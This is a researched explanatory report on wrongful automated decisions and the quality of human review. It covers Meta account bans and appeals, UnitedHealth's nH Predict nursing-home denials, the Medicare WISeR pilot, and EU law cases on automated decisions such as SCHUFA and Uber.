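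Kaplan's figure of 10% to 20% is mistakes as a share of removals, while the later figure of under 0.1% is mistakes as a share of all posts, so both could be true of the same quarter. For example, if users published a billion posts in a quarter and Meta removed five million, 15% of them wrongly, the 750,000 mistakes would equal 0.075% of all posts.

In July 2026, after the New York Times had reported on wrongful bans, Meta's spokesman Daniel Roberts said that the company's latest software catches 10% more violations than human moderators do, with 13% fewer mistakes. Neither figure shows what share of account bans is wrong. The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026) reports that he also said older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper raised. If his comparison holds for bans, the software would wrongly ban 870 people for every 1,000 that human moderators would. That is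 a good reason to use the software for the first decision, but those 870 people would still need a way to get their accounts back.

### Jasmine Ault's appeal

On 24 September 2026 Jasmine Ault, a marketing worker in Toronto, lost her 20-year-old Facebook account and two Instagram accounts, one from 2011 and one for her dog. Meta said only that the Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules", according to The Canadian Press' *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026). Ault had not posted on Facebook for years. She suspects a hacking attempt because she found suspicious logins from shortly before the ban and Meta had linked her phone number to somebody in India. Meta has not publicly explained the ban, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was correct.

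Ault asked for a review, and within minutes Meta told her that it had closed her case and that she couldn't appeal again, according to CBC reporting cited by SmarterArticles. She then paid US$14.99 for Meta Verified, a subscription that Meta says includes direct help from human agents. Another chatbot answered, told her that she had "reached her limit of support interactions" and closed her ticket. A containment measure would count each of these conversations as a success because none reached a human agent.

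When the news agency asked Meta about Ault, the company pointed to a post about its support tools. Meta had extended an AI support assistant to most of its markets in March 2026. The assistant can reset passwords, explain why a post was removed and show the status of an appeal. Meta (2026) wrote that most people who gave feedback on it reported a good experience. It also said that people would keep "a key role" in appeals of disabled accounts, which could mean that a person reads each appeal or only that people design the software that rejects them.

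People who have lost an account also have less access to the assistant than other users. Meta's *Customer support* page describes a rollout to users who can't log in, starting with "select cases" in the United States and Canada. Paid support through Meta Verified is also hard for them to get, because subscribers need an account. Some banned users told the Oversight Board that they had opened a new account to pay for support, got no useful help, and then lost the new account too, because Meta forbids banned users from opening another.

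Meta has reason not to make accounts easy to recover, since anyone asking to get back into an account may be the thief rather than the owner. In May 2026, according to The Next Web, hackers used Meta's customer service chatbot to target 34,000 Instagram accounts. Meta reported in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) that new account hacks had fallen by more than 30% worldwide in a year, and that the "relative success rate" of recovering hacked accounts had risen by more than 30% in the United States and Canada. The relative increase alone doesn't show what share of hacked accounts were recovered, because it could describe a rise from 10% to 13.1% or from 60% to 79%.

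The cost of reviewers is a weaker objection. If the 200,000 wrongly banned people in the earlier example all appealed, along with 800,000 whom Meta had banned correctly, about 100 full-time reviewers could read all one million appeals in a year at 12 minutes each. The main difficulty would be keeping the number of appeals that low, since people who run fake accounts in bulk could also appeal in bulk.

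### Getting through by other means

Several banned users went through a newspaper to reach someone who could help. Hackers took over the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a group called JuneteenthNY, and Meta then banned her over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the New York Times intervened, The Next Web reports.

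Meta also has a programme called Cross-Check, which adds human review before the company acts against certain high-profile accounts. In October 2026 the Oversight Board criticised the wrongful removal of an Instagram account linked to the American "No Kings" protest movement and asked why Cross-Check had not covered it, according to IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026). Placing reviewers where a mistake would do the most public damage is defensible, but it does not help someone like Archer, whose loss was large but private.

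Connections at Meta also matter to people who want an account banned. The Oversight Board's June 2026 decision concerned an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who had posted two images of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta did not review either threat promptly. The journalist complained to Meta employees she knew, who passed her complaint to internal teams. In the first review, Meta removed a post that called her a "whore" and added a strike, but missed the bullseyes. It found the threats and disabled the account only after a second escalation. The Board pointed out that a user without such contacts would have had no recourse.

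### The Oversight Board's decision of June 2026

Meta itself had referred the case to the Board. The account was close to the strike threshold but hadn't crossed it, so Meta banned it under the rule for egregious violations. On 4 June 2026 the Board upheld the ban. It found that the threats were credible and served no public interest, and that permanently removing the account was the least intrusive way to protect the journalist. It also agreed with Meta's removal of three other posts.

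Meta had restricted the man's account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but each restriction only stopped him from broadcasting live, and he made his threats in ordinary posts. The Oversight Board thought temporarily making an account read-only would be more likely to change a user's behaviour. It also wanted Meta to have the option of a long but temporary suspension for serious violations with mitigating circumstances. At present, the company's reviewers must choose between banning the user permanently and letting the strikes accumulate.

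The Board received more than 750 public comments that met its terms, mostly about bans other than the one in its case. Many came from users who said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child exploitation content, and others from users whose accounts a stranger had taken over. Commenters described appeals that Meta rejected within moments, apparently without human review, and photographs they could no longer download. These commenters had a grievance, and the Board called their experiences of appeals anecdotal. It could not measure how common wrongful bans are.

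Its main criticism was that users cannot find out what the rules are or what they have done. The information is spread over several pages, the line between "severe" and "egregious" violations is unclear, and Meta's reviewers have no detailed framework for deciding when one post justifies a ban. Different reviewers could therefore decide the same case differently.

The Board set out principles for Meta and other platforms:

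- A banned user should still be able to see the rule they broke, their past violations and the progress of any appeal.
- The platform should say what part automation played in the decision.
- Users should be able to give written reasons for an appeal, and borderline cases should have priority for human review.
- Transparency reports should count immediate bans separately from bans for accumulated strikes.

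The Board pointed out that an appeal that sends the same inputs through the same automated process will produce the same answer. Written reasons change the inputs. Archer could have written that the child in the video was her daughter, which might have affected even an automated decision.

SMEX, a digital rights group that runs a helpdesk for users in Lebanon and the surrounding region, welcomed the decision but wanted Meta to go further by allowing appeals for every violation and barring moderators from reviewing appeals against their own decisions. The Board treated the case as a pilot and formally issued only guiding principles, although SMEX and several news reports called them recommendations.

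Meta had little it was required to answer. It welcomed the decision, noted that the Board had upheld the ban and said it would give an initial response after a review, according to Androguider's *Meta's Oversight Board Calls for Transparency and Due Process in Account Bans* (2026). Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026) reported that Meta had promised to respond in two months. Meta doesn't appear to have published a formal response by early December.

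The Oversight Board expects to make formal recommendations in later account cases. On 2 December it announced one in *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026). The case concerns an Instagram account whose name contained a racial slur and whose profile picture showed Romanian fascists and dictators of the last century. When the Board decided the pilot, however, it had no mandate to take account cases from users, so Ault could not have brought hers.

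### Complaints under the EU's Digital Services Act

Camille Hanson, who has nearly a million followers and runs an English-teaching business from Portugal, lost her Meta accounts in March 2026 over alleged fraud. She appealed, and a week later Meta refused, writing, "You cannot request another review of this decision," according to The Next Web. That may have been true within Meta, but European Union law lets users take such disputes outside the company.

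The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires a platform to give reasons when it restricts an account. Under Article 20, the platform must also let the user complain to it electronically, free of charge, for at least six months after the decision. If the complaint contains sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse the decision without undue delay. The platform may not decide complaints solely by automated means, and suitably qualified staff must supervise the decisions. Instantly rejecting a complaint with no human involvement would therefore be hard to defend in the EU, although the article doesn't specify how closely a person must review each complaint.

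Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to any out-of-court body that a national regulator has certified to handle it. The user pays nothing or a nominal fee. The platform must engage with the body in good faith, but the body can't impose a settlement on it. Either side can still go to court.

One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. It asks the platform for the content behind the decision, then judges whether the decision followed the platform's own policies, with reference to human rights. It takes 65 days on average to reach its own decision. Its *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026 is the best public evidence on what happens when an outsider reviews these cases, and it also shows that banned users seldom get such a review.

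### What the Appeals Centre's figures measure

The Centre received more than 24,000 disputes in the year and accepted about 12,400 as eligible. By the end of March it had made more than 10,200 decisions. Where it could review the content, it overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 cases (59%) and upheld it in 1,193. The other 7,378 were default decisions, which the Centre makes in the user's favour when the platform doesn't send the content.

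The 59% figure is very weak evidence about bans, because only about 45 of the 1,714 overturned decisions concerned suspended accounts. About 1,350 concerned content that a platform had left up and the user wanted removed, often hate speech.

| The user's complaint | Eligible disputes | Decided on the content | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform left content up | nearly 5,000 | more than 2,100 | 63% |
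| The platform removed content | about 2,000 | nearly 600 | 52% |
| The platform suspended an account | more than 5,000 | fewer than 150 | 35% |

The overturn rate covers only the bans that people appeal, so a rate of 35% doesn't mean that platforms get 35% of their bans wrong. Suppose a platform bans 100,000 people in a month and 1,000 of the bans are mistakes, an error rate of 1%. If 300 of the people banned by mistake and 200 of those banned correctly appeal to an outside body, it will overturn 60% of the cases. If 2,700 of those banned correctly appeal instead of 200, the overturn rate will drop to 10%, even though the platform's error rate is still 1%.

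The 35% figure also depends on which files the platforms send. It understates how often the Centre would side with users in the remaining cases if the platforms mostly send files that show an obvious violation, and overstates it if the files they can't produce mostly involve fraudsters. Of more than 5,000 eligible suspensions, the Centre has judged about 45 to be wrong and about 90 to be right. If it had reviewed them all, its overturn rate could in principle have been anywhere between 1% and 98%.

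Some of the overturned decisions will also be matters of judgement, especially about hate speech, where two careful reviewers can read the same policy differently. The figures do show that some mistaken bans stay in place until an outsider examines them. But the Centre agreed with about two thirds of the suspensions it examined, and with three quarters of TikTok's, which gives the platforms some support.

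### When the platform sends nothing

Default decisions are much more common for suspended accounts than for content that is still online. When a user complains about a post that a platform has left up, the Centre can follow the link and view it, but once a platform has disabled an account, the evidence may exist only on the platform's own systems. Meta sent the Centre the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts, or about 2%.

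Appeals Centre Europe asks platforms for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. It says they sometimes reply that they can't find it, even when the user has supplied all the details the platforms agreed would be enough, and sometimes send only the short biography from the user's profile. In some cases, platforms argue that a ban for repeatedly sharing possibly violating content falls outside Article 21, which the Centre disputes.

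The platforms may have a reasonable point about the request itself, because most of the eligible suspensions were for alleged breaches of account policies, and a ban for how somebody uses an account may not rest on any single post. If the ban followed a series of strikes, the last post accounts for only the last strike. In such cases, the platform could send the strike history or the signals that led to the ban, so that an outsider has something to assess. The platforms, dispute bodies, regulators and the European Commission are discussing common standards for this in 2026.

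When the Centre issues a default decision, it tells both sides that it has found in the user's favour. But nobody outside the platform has considered whether the ban was right, and the platform doesn't have to lift it. Users write to the Centre every week to say the process has fallen short of their expectations.

Even a decision on the merits is not binding, though platforms sometimes follow it. A Romanian user whom TikTok had suspended for hate speech complained in March 2025, and the Centre found that the post did not break the policy. It recommended that TikTok restore the post and remove the strike, and TikTok reported that it had. In other cases platforms reject the decision or don't reply. Three civil society groups had obtained more than 1,000 decisions about content that platforms had left up, and the Centre knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out. It has no consistent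 data on whether platforms carried out its other decisions, so a banned user can't use its overturn rate to estimate their chance of getting the account back.

If the platform ignores a user, they can go to court, where a reasoned decision might help as evidence. A default decision would help less because it contains no finding about the account. Delay also matters because Meta told Hanson that it would permanently delete all her information, and a favourable decision after 65 days can't restore any photographs Meta has already deleted.

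### Cases the Appeals Centre does not accept

About 9,000 of the more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts were ineligible because they lacked information or fell outside the Centre's scope. The Centre doesn't take disputes about child sexual abuse material, hacked accounts, impersonation or copyright.

The first two exclusions have plausible reasons. An outside reviewer can't simply ask a company to send suspected images of child abuse, which are illegal to possess in most countries. To decide whether a hijacker posted something, the reviewer would need login records and proof of identity, and knowing the platform's content policies would be little help.

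But both complaints came up repeatedly in the 2025 ban waves and in the comments to the Oversight Board. The exclusions therefore leave some of the most serious alleged mistakes out of the 35% figure, and people who face the worst accusation cannot get this form of review. Archer's case involved no illegal image to protect anyone from, but an outsider could only have established that by looking at what Meta had flagged. An EU resident in that position can still complain to Meta under Article 20, look for another certified body that accepts such cases, or sue.

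## nH Predict and the denial of nursing-home care

Older Americans who dispute a health insurer's decision have a stronger right of appeal than a banned Instagram user, but often much less time to use it. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger disabled people, pays for a stay in a skilled nursing facility only while the patient needs daily nursing or rehabilitation that can't practically be provided elsewhere. In 2024 about 33 million people received their Medicare benefits through Medicare Advantage plans run by private insurers, which decide when a patient no longer needs the facility. UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, has used a program called nH Predict since 2019 to predict when that will be.

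### How a prediction can end payment

nH Predict comes from naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth bought in 2020 for $2.5 billion. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), filed by patients and their families, the software compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar patients in a database of six million. It then estimates a length of stay and a discharge date. The company's own description, in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), adds that the tool estimates how much function the patient will regain and how much help she will need at home. Staff can use this to order safety devices or arrange home care before she leaves.

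This kind of prediction describes a group of patients. Suppose 100 earlier patients resemble a woman with a broken hip, and half of them were ready to leave by day 17. Seventeen days is a sensible prediction for her and useful for planning. But an insurer that stopped paying for all such patients on day 17 would cut off half of them too early, even though the software had made no mistake.

UnitedHealth says it doesn't use the tool this way. About 1,500 naviHealth care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, follow patients during their stays. nH Predict helps them choose when to review whether a patient still needs the facility, but they have the final say over the schedule. On the review date, the coordinator collects the facility's records and either authorises more days or refers the case to a medical director, a doctor working for naviHealth. Only a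 medical director can refuse coverage, and UnitedHealth says these doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

Even on this account, the prediction affects when someone reviews whether payment should stop. An early review could stop payment sooner, and frequent reviews create more chances to stop it. If doctors wrongly refused coverage in 5% of reviews, a patient reviewed once would have a 5% risk of losing coverage by mistake, and a patient reviewed four times would have a risk of about 19%.

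### The allegations in Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

The lawsuit began in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Gene Lokken, whose estate is the first plaintiff, went into hospital in Wisconsin in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle. UnitedHealth Group admits in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) that he was having physical therapy in early July, that appeals followed its denial of coverage, and that his plan did not cover his care after the denial, but it denies that software made the coverage decision.

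The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to overrule patients' own doctors and pressed its staff to follow the predictions. They say the company set targets to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated. They cite an investigation by the health news site STAT. Healthcare Dive reported in 2023 that the investigation found the company had pressured employees to use the algorithm and to deny payment for care beyond the predicted date. UnitedHealth denies these allegations too.

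One per cent of a 17-day stay is about four hours, so if the alleged target applied to each patient, coordinators would have had almost no discretion. If it applied to an average across their patients, a coordinator could have given one patient an extra week only by shortening other patients' stays. Either way, coordinators would have taken a risk by using their official power to approve more days. The Polish job-centre clerks who feared trouble for rejecting a computer's profile were in a similar position.

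The procedure that UnitedHealth describes has the opposite bias. It makes approval easier than refusal, because a coordinator can approve more days alone but needs a doctor to refuse them. The protection a doctor provides depends partly on workload. naviHealth has about 122 medical directors, who also handle cases for other insurers. If each of the 1,500 coordinators referred one case a day, each doctor would receive about 12. If each referred three, each doctor would receive about 37 and have about 13 minutes per case in an eight-hour day.

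### Where the case stands

No court has decided whether nH Predict determined anyone's coverage. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act displaces them. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith to continue. According to UnitedHealth's plan documents, "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions, so the remaining question is whether they did. The court will not rule on whether Lokken needed more care.

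The *Order* (2026) issued on 9 March by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce records of how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors. These records could settle the dispute about the 1% target. The company does not have to disclose the tool's data, rules or source code.

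The judge cited a 2024 Senate staff investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This finding is the strongest published evidence for the plaintiffs. But UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's staff and procedures at the same time as its software, so the increase does not show how much the software contributed.

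In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent everyone affected, and required the case to be ready for trial by December 2027. Those dates may slip because in September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to add a new defence and told both sides to propose extensions. The defence rests on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from revising prices that a company has filed with a regulator. It matters because of the money the patients are seeking. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), they argue that they overpaid for plans that did not provide the promised human review. They want the excess premiums back or, failing that, compensation for the breach.

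Two of the eight named plaintiffs were estates when the patients amended their complaint in April 2024. By September 2026, representatives had taken over for three more plaintiffs who had died.

### The claim of a 90% error rate

The plaintiffs begin their complaint by alleging that UnitedHealth knew its model had a 90% error rate. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) reports that social media posts were still presenting this as breaking news in September 2026.

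The figure is an inference from appeals. Later in the complaint, the plaintiffs say that insurers' internal reviewers and federal administrative judges reverse over 90% of denials. They make this claim "upon information and belief", which means they believe it but do not claim to know it first-hand. UnitedHealth denies it and says the number seems to come from data on the whole Medicare Advantage market.

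The 90% can only refer to appealed denials, because the plaintiffs also say that roughly 0.2% of policyholders appeal. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would have checked the other 9,980. The 0.2% is a poor estimate here because it comes from 2021 data on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, a different insurance market.

Appealed denials, like the social media bans that reach Appeals Centre Europe, are not a random sample. A family is more likely to appeal if the patient's doctor strongly disagrees with the insurer and the medical records are good. This would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate among all denials. Selection bias can also lower the reversal rate, because a confused patient with no relatives nearby may have an excellent case and never appeal.

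A reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was wrong on the evidence available, because the doctor may have left out a document and supplied it on appeal. The reversal rate also depends on the appeal system. In Medicare Advantage, an independent reviewer automatically examines any denial that the insurer upholds. The health department's inspector general has suggested that this encourages insurers to look harder at their own denials first. This may help explain why insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage in 2025 but 47% in Medicaid managed care, which has no such automatic review, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026).

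None of these figures measures the accuracy of nH Predict, which predicts a length of stay in days. Comparing its predictions with actual stays could make the software look more accurate than it is. If payment stops on the predicted day and the family can't afford to continue, the patient leaves and the prediction looks perfect. In a fairer test, doctors who had not seen the prediction would judge when each patient was ready to go home, and the sample would include people who never appealed.

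### What happens to 1,000 denials

KFF, a health policy research organisation, has better figures on appeals across Medicare Advantage. They cover prior authorisation, in which a doctor must get the insurer's approval before providing a service. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total.

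Of every 1,000 denials, patients or their doctors appealed 115. The insurers reversed about 93 of these, wholly or partly, and upheld 22, which then went to the independent reviewer. The other 885 denials stood without an appeal. If those had also been appealed, and insurers had reversed them at a tenth of the rate for the appealed denials, about 71 more patients would have won. At half the rate, about 357 more would have won.

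The 2025 figures cover only the largest insurers, which denied 12% of standard requests. They don't include the number of appeals, so 2024 is the latest year for which the whole calculation is possible. If patients again appealed 115 of every 1,000 denials, the 67% reversal rate would mean that about 77 of those 1,000 denials were overturned.

UnitedHealth had the highest denial rate among the large insurers in both 2024 (12.8%) and 2025 (17% of standard requests). But in 2024 it received only one request per member, while Humana received 2.2 per member and denied 5.8% of them, so both insurers issued about 13 denials per 100 members. An insurer that requires approval for many routine services will have a low denial rate because it approves nearly all of those requests.

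KFF's figures combine nursing-home care with every other service that needs approval, because the government has not collected the data by type of service. It is piloting more detailed reporting in 2026 and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027. Patients whose insurer stops paying partway through a stay have a different route of appeal. They can go to a Quality Improvement Organization, an independent body that can reinstate coverage. If the organization refuses, they can ask it to reconsider, then appeal to an administrative law judge and finally to the Medicare Appeals Council.

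### Why few patients appeal, and the cost of delay

A patient in a nursing facility may get only two days' notice that her coverage is ending. The standard notice does not give the detailed reasons, which the insurer has to provide only if she appeals, so she must decide whether to appeal before seeing them. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth's staff also refuse to give patients and doctors their nH Predict reports, calling them proprietary, which the company denies.

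KFF describes appeals as complicated and time-consuming for patients and doctors. Some denials may not be worth appealing, since 27% of those in 2024 were partial, such as approval of 10 therapy sessions out of 14. But a person recovering from a serious illness may also be too ill to fill in the forms. The plaintiffs allege that after a successful appeal, UnitedHealth immediately asks for updated medical records so that it can start the process again. The company also denies this.

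During an appeal, the patient must either leave or pay, so a successful appeal is worth much less to a poorer patient. Suppose the facility charges $400 a day and the appeal takes 30 days to succeed. If the patient can find $12,000, she stays and the insurer can reimburse her. Otherwise she goes home, misses a month of therapy and has no bill to claim for. The insurer can authorise a new stay, but that may not restore the strength she would have regained.

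### Federal rules and California's SB 1120

Federal rules already limit how UnitedHealth can use a prediction. Since the 2024 plan year, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to follow the same coverage criteria as traditional Medicare, in which the government pays for care directly. They can use prior authorisation only to confirm a diagnosis or check that care is medically necessary. In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, told insurers that software may help predict how long a patient will stay, but that they cannot end coverage because of that prediction alone and must reassess the individual patient's condition.

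The word "alone" still allows heavy reliance on the software. A doctor who glances at the patient's file and then follows the prediction has relied on something besides the software.

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, or SB 1120, took effect in January 2025. It requires a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to make any decision to deny, delay or change care based on medical necessity. Software that insurers use in these reviews must consider the patient's medical history and circumstances, and can't base a decision solely on data about a group. That would rule out applying the 17-day prediction automatically to the woman with the broken hip.

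However, the act probably does little for patients like Lokken. It governs insurers under state law, and the federal preemption that defeated most of the claims in his case would probably also block its use against Medicare Advantage plans. It also sets no minimum time for a doctor's review. Courts have considered how much scrutiny makes a human review meaningful, but mainly in other fields.

### The WISeR pilot

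While these rules restrict private insurers' use of software, the government has been introducing AI-assisted review into traditional Medicare. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, started on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and will run until the end of 2031, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. The model requires doctors to get approval for services that CMS considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes, some back pain treatments and implanted nerve stimulators, but it doesn't cover nursing-home stays.

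A private technology company handles the requests in each state. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that a human clinician must review every denial. The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim, but they lose that share if the patient wins on appeal.

That penalty is weak if few people appeal. In traditional Medicare in 2022, patients or providers appealed 6.4% of prior authorisation denials and won 28.7% of those appeals. If WISeR followed the same pattern, a company would lose its payment on about 18 of every 1,000 denials. In those cases it would forgo only its fee, and the patient would already have waited for treatment.

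Early figures from Texas suggest that the clinicians do change results. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites Washington Post reporting that Cohere Health, the contractor there, initially approved about 62% of requests, and that approvals rose to 84% after physician review. About 22 of every 38 requests that failed at first were therefore approved later. The Polish clerks, by contrast, accepted almost every automated result, although new paperwork may account for some of the changes in Texas. The Texas figures also mean that many patients waited for an approval that a better first stage might have given them at once.

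In a study published in JAMA in October 2026, Neprash and Barnett compared the six states with others over the pilot's first six months. According to Levin-Scherz's summary, *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (2026), use of epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% and use of other targeted services by about 20%, with no significant change in services outside the pilot. *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (Brown University School of Public Health, 2026) also describes the declines as significant. The data included patients outside Medicare, so the figures don't show the effect on Medicare patients alone.

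Many experts consider these services wasteful, and CMS can reasonably count the fall in procedures as a success if most of the missing ones were. But some patients benefit from these services, and a count of procedures doesn't show which patients those are. Some doctors may also have stopped making requests to avoid the paperwork. The procedures they didn't request would add to the fall but wouldn't appear in any count of denials or appeals.

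Much of what the public knows about WISeR's operation comes from a lawsuit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued CMS for its records in March 2026 and published about 1,000 pages in September. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) writes for the group that the records show widespread delays and denials, "operational chaos" and reports of patient harm. The foundation is a critic of the programme, and reports of harm do not prove that WISeR caused it. But letters released in October show that CMS itself confronted four of the six contractors between January and March about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials that it questioned.

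Senate Democrats tried to end the WISeR pilot in July but lost on a party-line vote (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, a report from Sen. Cantwell's office, describes longer waits, using data from 16 hospitals in Washington state. In June, a congressional letter published by the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) asked CMS for waiting times, appeal rates and the numbers of requests that contractors approved, refused or dismissed in each state. If CMS released these figures along with the outcomes of the appeals, outsiders could work out how many of every 1,000 WISeR denials are appealed and overturned, as they can for Medicare Advantage.

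## What courts and laws require of a human reviewer

California's SB 1120 does not specify how closely a doctor must review a case before refusing care. European courts have faced the same question for longer. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, has special rules for decisions made without a human. If a company accused of breaking these rules argues that a human was involved, the court has to determine what that person did.

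### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

There are three exceptions. An organisation may let software decide if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

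The word "solely" seems to let companies avoid the rule by having an employee click "confirm" on every result. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidance finalised in 2018. They wrote that human oversight must be more than a "token gesture", and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

A side effect of Article 22 is that a human's mistake can be harder to contest than a machine's. If software wrongly refuses a loan, the applicant can demand that a person look at it, but Article 22 gives her no right to a second look if a loan officer read the application carefully and wrongly refused it. Most people would probably still prefer to have the loan officer decide.

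### The SCHUFA ruling and a refused loan

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it had on her and told it to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her her score and a general outline of its method but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

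In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score in making, carrying out or ending a contract. The German court that referred the case said a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The judges were also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's action counted as a decision, the lender would have to explain a score it had not calculated, while the agency that could explain the score would have no duty to do so.

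Suppose a woman applies for a loan and the agency gives her a score of 62, below the bank's cut-off of 70. A loan officer sees the score along with her payslips and bank statements. If the bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants who score below 70, whatever their payslips show, it draws strongly on the score, and the agency made an automated decision when it calculated her score. If officers read the files and approve 40 of those 100 applicants, the score looks more like one factor among several. The Court set no percentage, so a bank that approves 10 of them can't be sure whether it draws strongly on the score.

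The ruling applies even if all 98 people were bad risks. This seems right, since an applicant can't find out whether the score was wrong until somebody checks it.

The agency can delete a debt the woman has already repaid and recalculate her score as 74, but only the bank can lend her the money, so she may have to persuade both to get a remedy. Whether the bank's refusal was also an automated decision depends on what its loan officer did. The Court left it to the German court to decide whether German law authorised the scoring.

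In February 2025 the Court went further on explanations. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract worth €10 a month, and the Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Sending her the algorithm would not be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much she may see.

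### Uber's and Ola's reviewers

Drivers in Britain and Portugal brought cases under the same article against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided the cases on 4 April 2023.

Uber had closed drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. It said its software only flagged suspicious activity, a specialist risk team investigated each flag, and at least two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account permanently. A lower court accepted this explanation in 2021. The appeal court rejected it for the drivers whose claims succeeded, and described the human involvement as not much more than a purely symbolic act. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge its reviewers had, and there was no sign that any of them had talked to the drivers before deciding.

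How much protection a second reviewer adds depends on whether the two judge independently. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms one mistaken fraud flag in five. If they judge independently, both will confirm only 4% of the mistaken flags. If they read the same log and reason about it in the same way, the figure will stay close to 20%. Talking to the driver could reduce it much more, because he may know something the log doesn't contain, such as that he changed phones that morning.

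In Ola's case, the lower court had found that software, with no human involved, deducted money from drivers' pay for rides it classified as invalid. The appeal court ordered Ola to explain other parts of its system too, including the "fraud probability scores" and earnings profiles that affected which rides it offered each driver.

The court ruled mainly on what the companies had to tell the drivers. It did not find that the drivers were innocent of fraud. Uber was slow to comply, and in October 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered it to pay €584,000 (146 days of delay at €4,000 a day) for failing to give two drivers the required explanation.

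The rulings don't bind courts outside the Netherlands. But they sensibly put the burden of proof on the company, because only the company knows who reviewed the case, what that person saw and how long they spent on it.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU has since put much of what those drivers argued for into the Platform Work Directive, a law adopted in October 2024 for people who find work through apps. The directive is best known for presuming that many of these workers are employees, but its main rules on automated decisions also protect workers who really are self-employed.

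Article 10 requires a platform to have enough staff to oversee its automated systems. Those staff need the competence, training and authority to do the job, including the power to override automated decisions. The platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise punish them for doing it, a protection the Polish job-centre clerks did not have. At least every two years, the platform must also evaluate how its systems' decisions affect workers, and it must change or stop using any system found to carry a high risk of discrimination.

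The same article requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. It doesn't specify how much thought the human must give the decision. A worker could argue from the Uber ruling that a click alone doesn't count as a decision, and would have a good chance of winning.

Article 11 sets out what the worker can do. Suppose a platform suspends a courier's account on a Monday:

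- He must have written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect.
- He can discuss the facts with a contact person who has the authority and training for that role.
- If he asks for a review, the platform must give him a precise, reasoned reply in writing within two weeks.
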